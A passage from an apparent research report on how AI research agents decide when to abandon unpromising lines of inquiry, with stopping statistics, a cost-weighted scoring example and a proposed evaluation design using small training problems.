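Δ is positive if an agent stops because useless results have accumulated, and zero if it stops based only on elapsed time. For all four models with downloadable weights, Δ was slightly negative (between −0.02 and −0.11) when they worked without help. It rose to between 0.33 and 0.37 when the scaffold forced an answer after five useless results in a row.

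The seven agents correctly called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but after five such results in a row, five of the seven gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Telling the smaller models their step budget made them answer, but usually on the last permitted step. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth step to the sixteenth and did not make them right more often.

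If nobody states a budget, each model may apply its own. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents worked without a stated budget to write programs that played games. Their typical stopping points ranged from about 102,000 tokens of new input for one model to 1.3 million for another. A fair test therefore has to state a budget and vary it.

### Scoring by what success is worth

Suppose two agents each consider 100 lines of inquiry, of which 20 are good. Finishing a line takes 5 units of compute, and both agents use the same amount of compute before deciding which lines to drop. Agent A drops 70 bad lines and eight good ones. Agent B drops 40 bad lines and one good one.

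| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines finished | 22 | 59 |
| Good lines finished | 12 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 59% |
| Net value if a success pays 20 | 130 | 85 |
| Net value if a success pays 40 | 370 | 465 |

If each success is worth 20, A's net payoff is 12 × 20 − 22 × 5 = 130. B finishes seven more good lines than A but spends 185 more, so B is better once a success is worth more than 185/7, or about 26. A single accuracy score makes A look far better whatever a success is worth. Giving both errors equal weight, by averaging the share of bad lines dropped and the share of good lines kept, doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the two agents look almost the same, with 73.8% for A and 72.5% for B.

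A test should therefore report separately how many good lines of inquiry an agent drops and how many bad ones it finishes. Each laboratory can then weight the two errors by how much each matters to its own work.

### A test for research agents

A laboratory could test the timing of quitting with 100 small training problems like those in the nanoGPT speedrun, where one training run takes about 1.4 GPU-hours. Each problem comes with a proposed line of inquiry. The examiners confirm beforehand, through repeated, carefully tuned runs, that half of the lines produce a worthwhile gain and half do not.

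The hopeless lines of inquiry should look like the good ones at first. For example, the good and hopeless versions of a data-cleaning task could contain the same number of wrong answers. In the hopeless version, all the wrong answers would be in a type of problem that the final exam leaves out, so removing them would not raise the score. Some good lines should also fail at first, because of a planted bug or a first test that is too small, so that an agent that quits after any failure loses points.

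The instructions would state the share of good lines, the payoff for a success, the compute budget and a fixed price for compute. The agent could continue, redesign the experiment, ask for help, or stop and return the rest of the budget. The agents in the shadow evaluations lacked this last option. Since the examiners know the odds and the noise, they can calculate when an ideal researcher would quit. They should score an agent by how much expected value it loses by stopping earlier or later than that, rather than by how many steps it is off, because one extra experiment often hardly matters.

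Every agent would attempt each problem with a limit of ten training runs, then start fresh with a limit of 20. If an agent spends twice as long on hopeless lines under the higher limit, it is probably basing its decision to quit on the limit, because the fixed price gives it no reason to use the extra compute. After each round, the examiners would ask a separate copy of the agent how likely the line is to succeed. This would help them distinguish an agent that forecasts poorly, like those in BAGEN, from one that forecasts well but doesn't act on its forecasts.

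The examiners would also give the agent a set of open questions, to check whether the results carry over to real research. They would choose 20 of the lines it dropped at random and have fresh copies of the agent continue each one three times, with up to ten training runs per attempt. These continuations would take at most 840 GPU-hours and the main test up to 4,200. Together they would use about a third of the compute of the May speedrun, not counting the examiners' own training runs.

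Fifty good lines would still give only a rough estimate of how often an agent drops good lines. If it dropped 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from 26% to 55%. That is precise enough to tell agent A from agent B, but not to detect a small improvement from a new training method. If good lines are rarer in the laboratory's own work than in the test, the laboratory should also reweight the results to reflect that.

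An agent's behavior on short problems may not predict how it handles a project that lasts for weeks. A laboratory could test this by saving long runs at regular intervals, choosing a few of the saved points at random, and continuing from each one both with the agent's current approach and with a different one. Random selection would avoid the main weakness of the forks by Lim and colleagues, who chose the points themselves.
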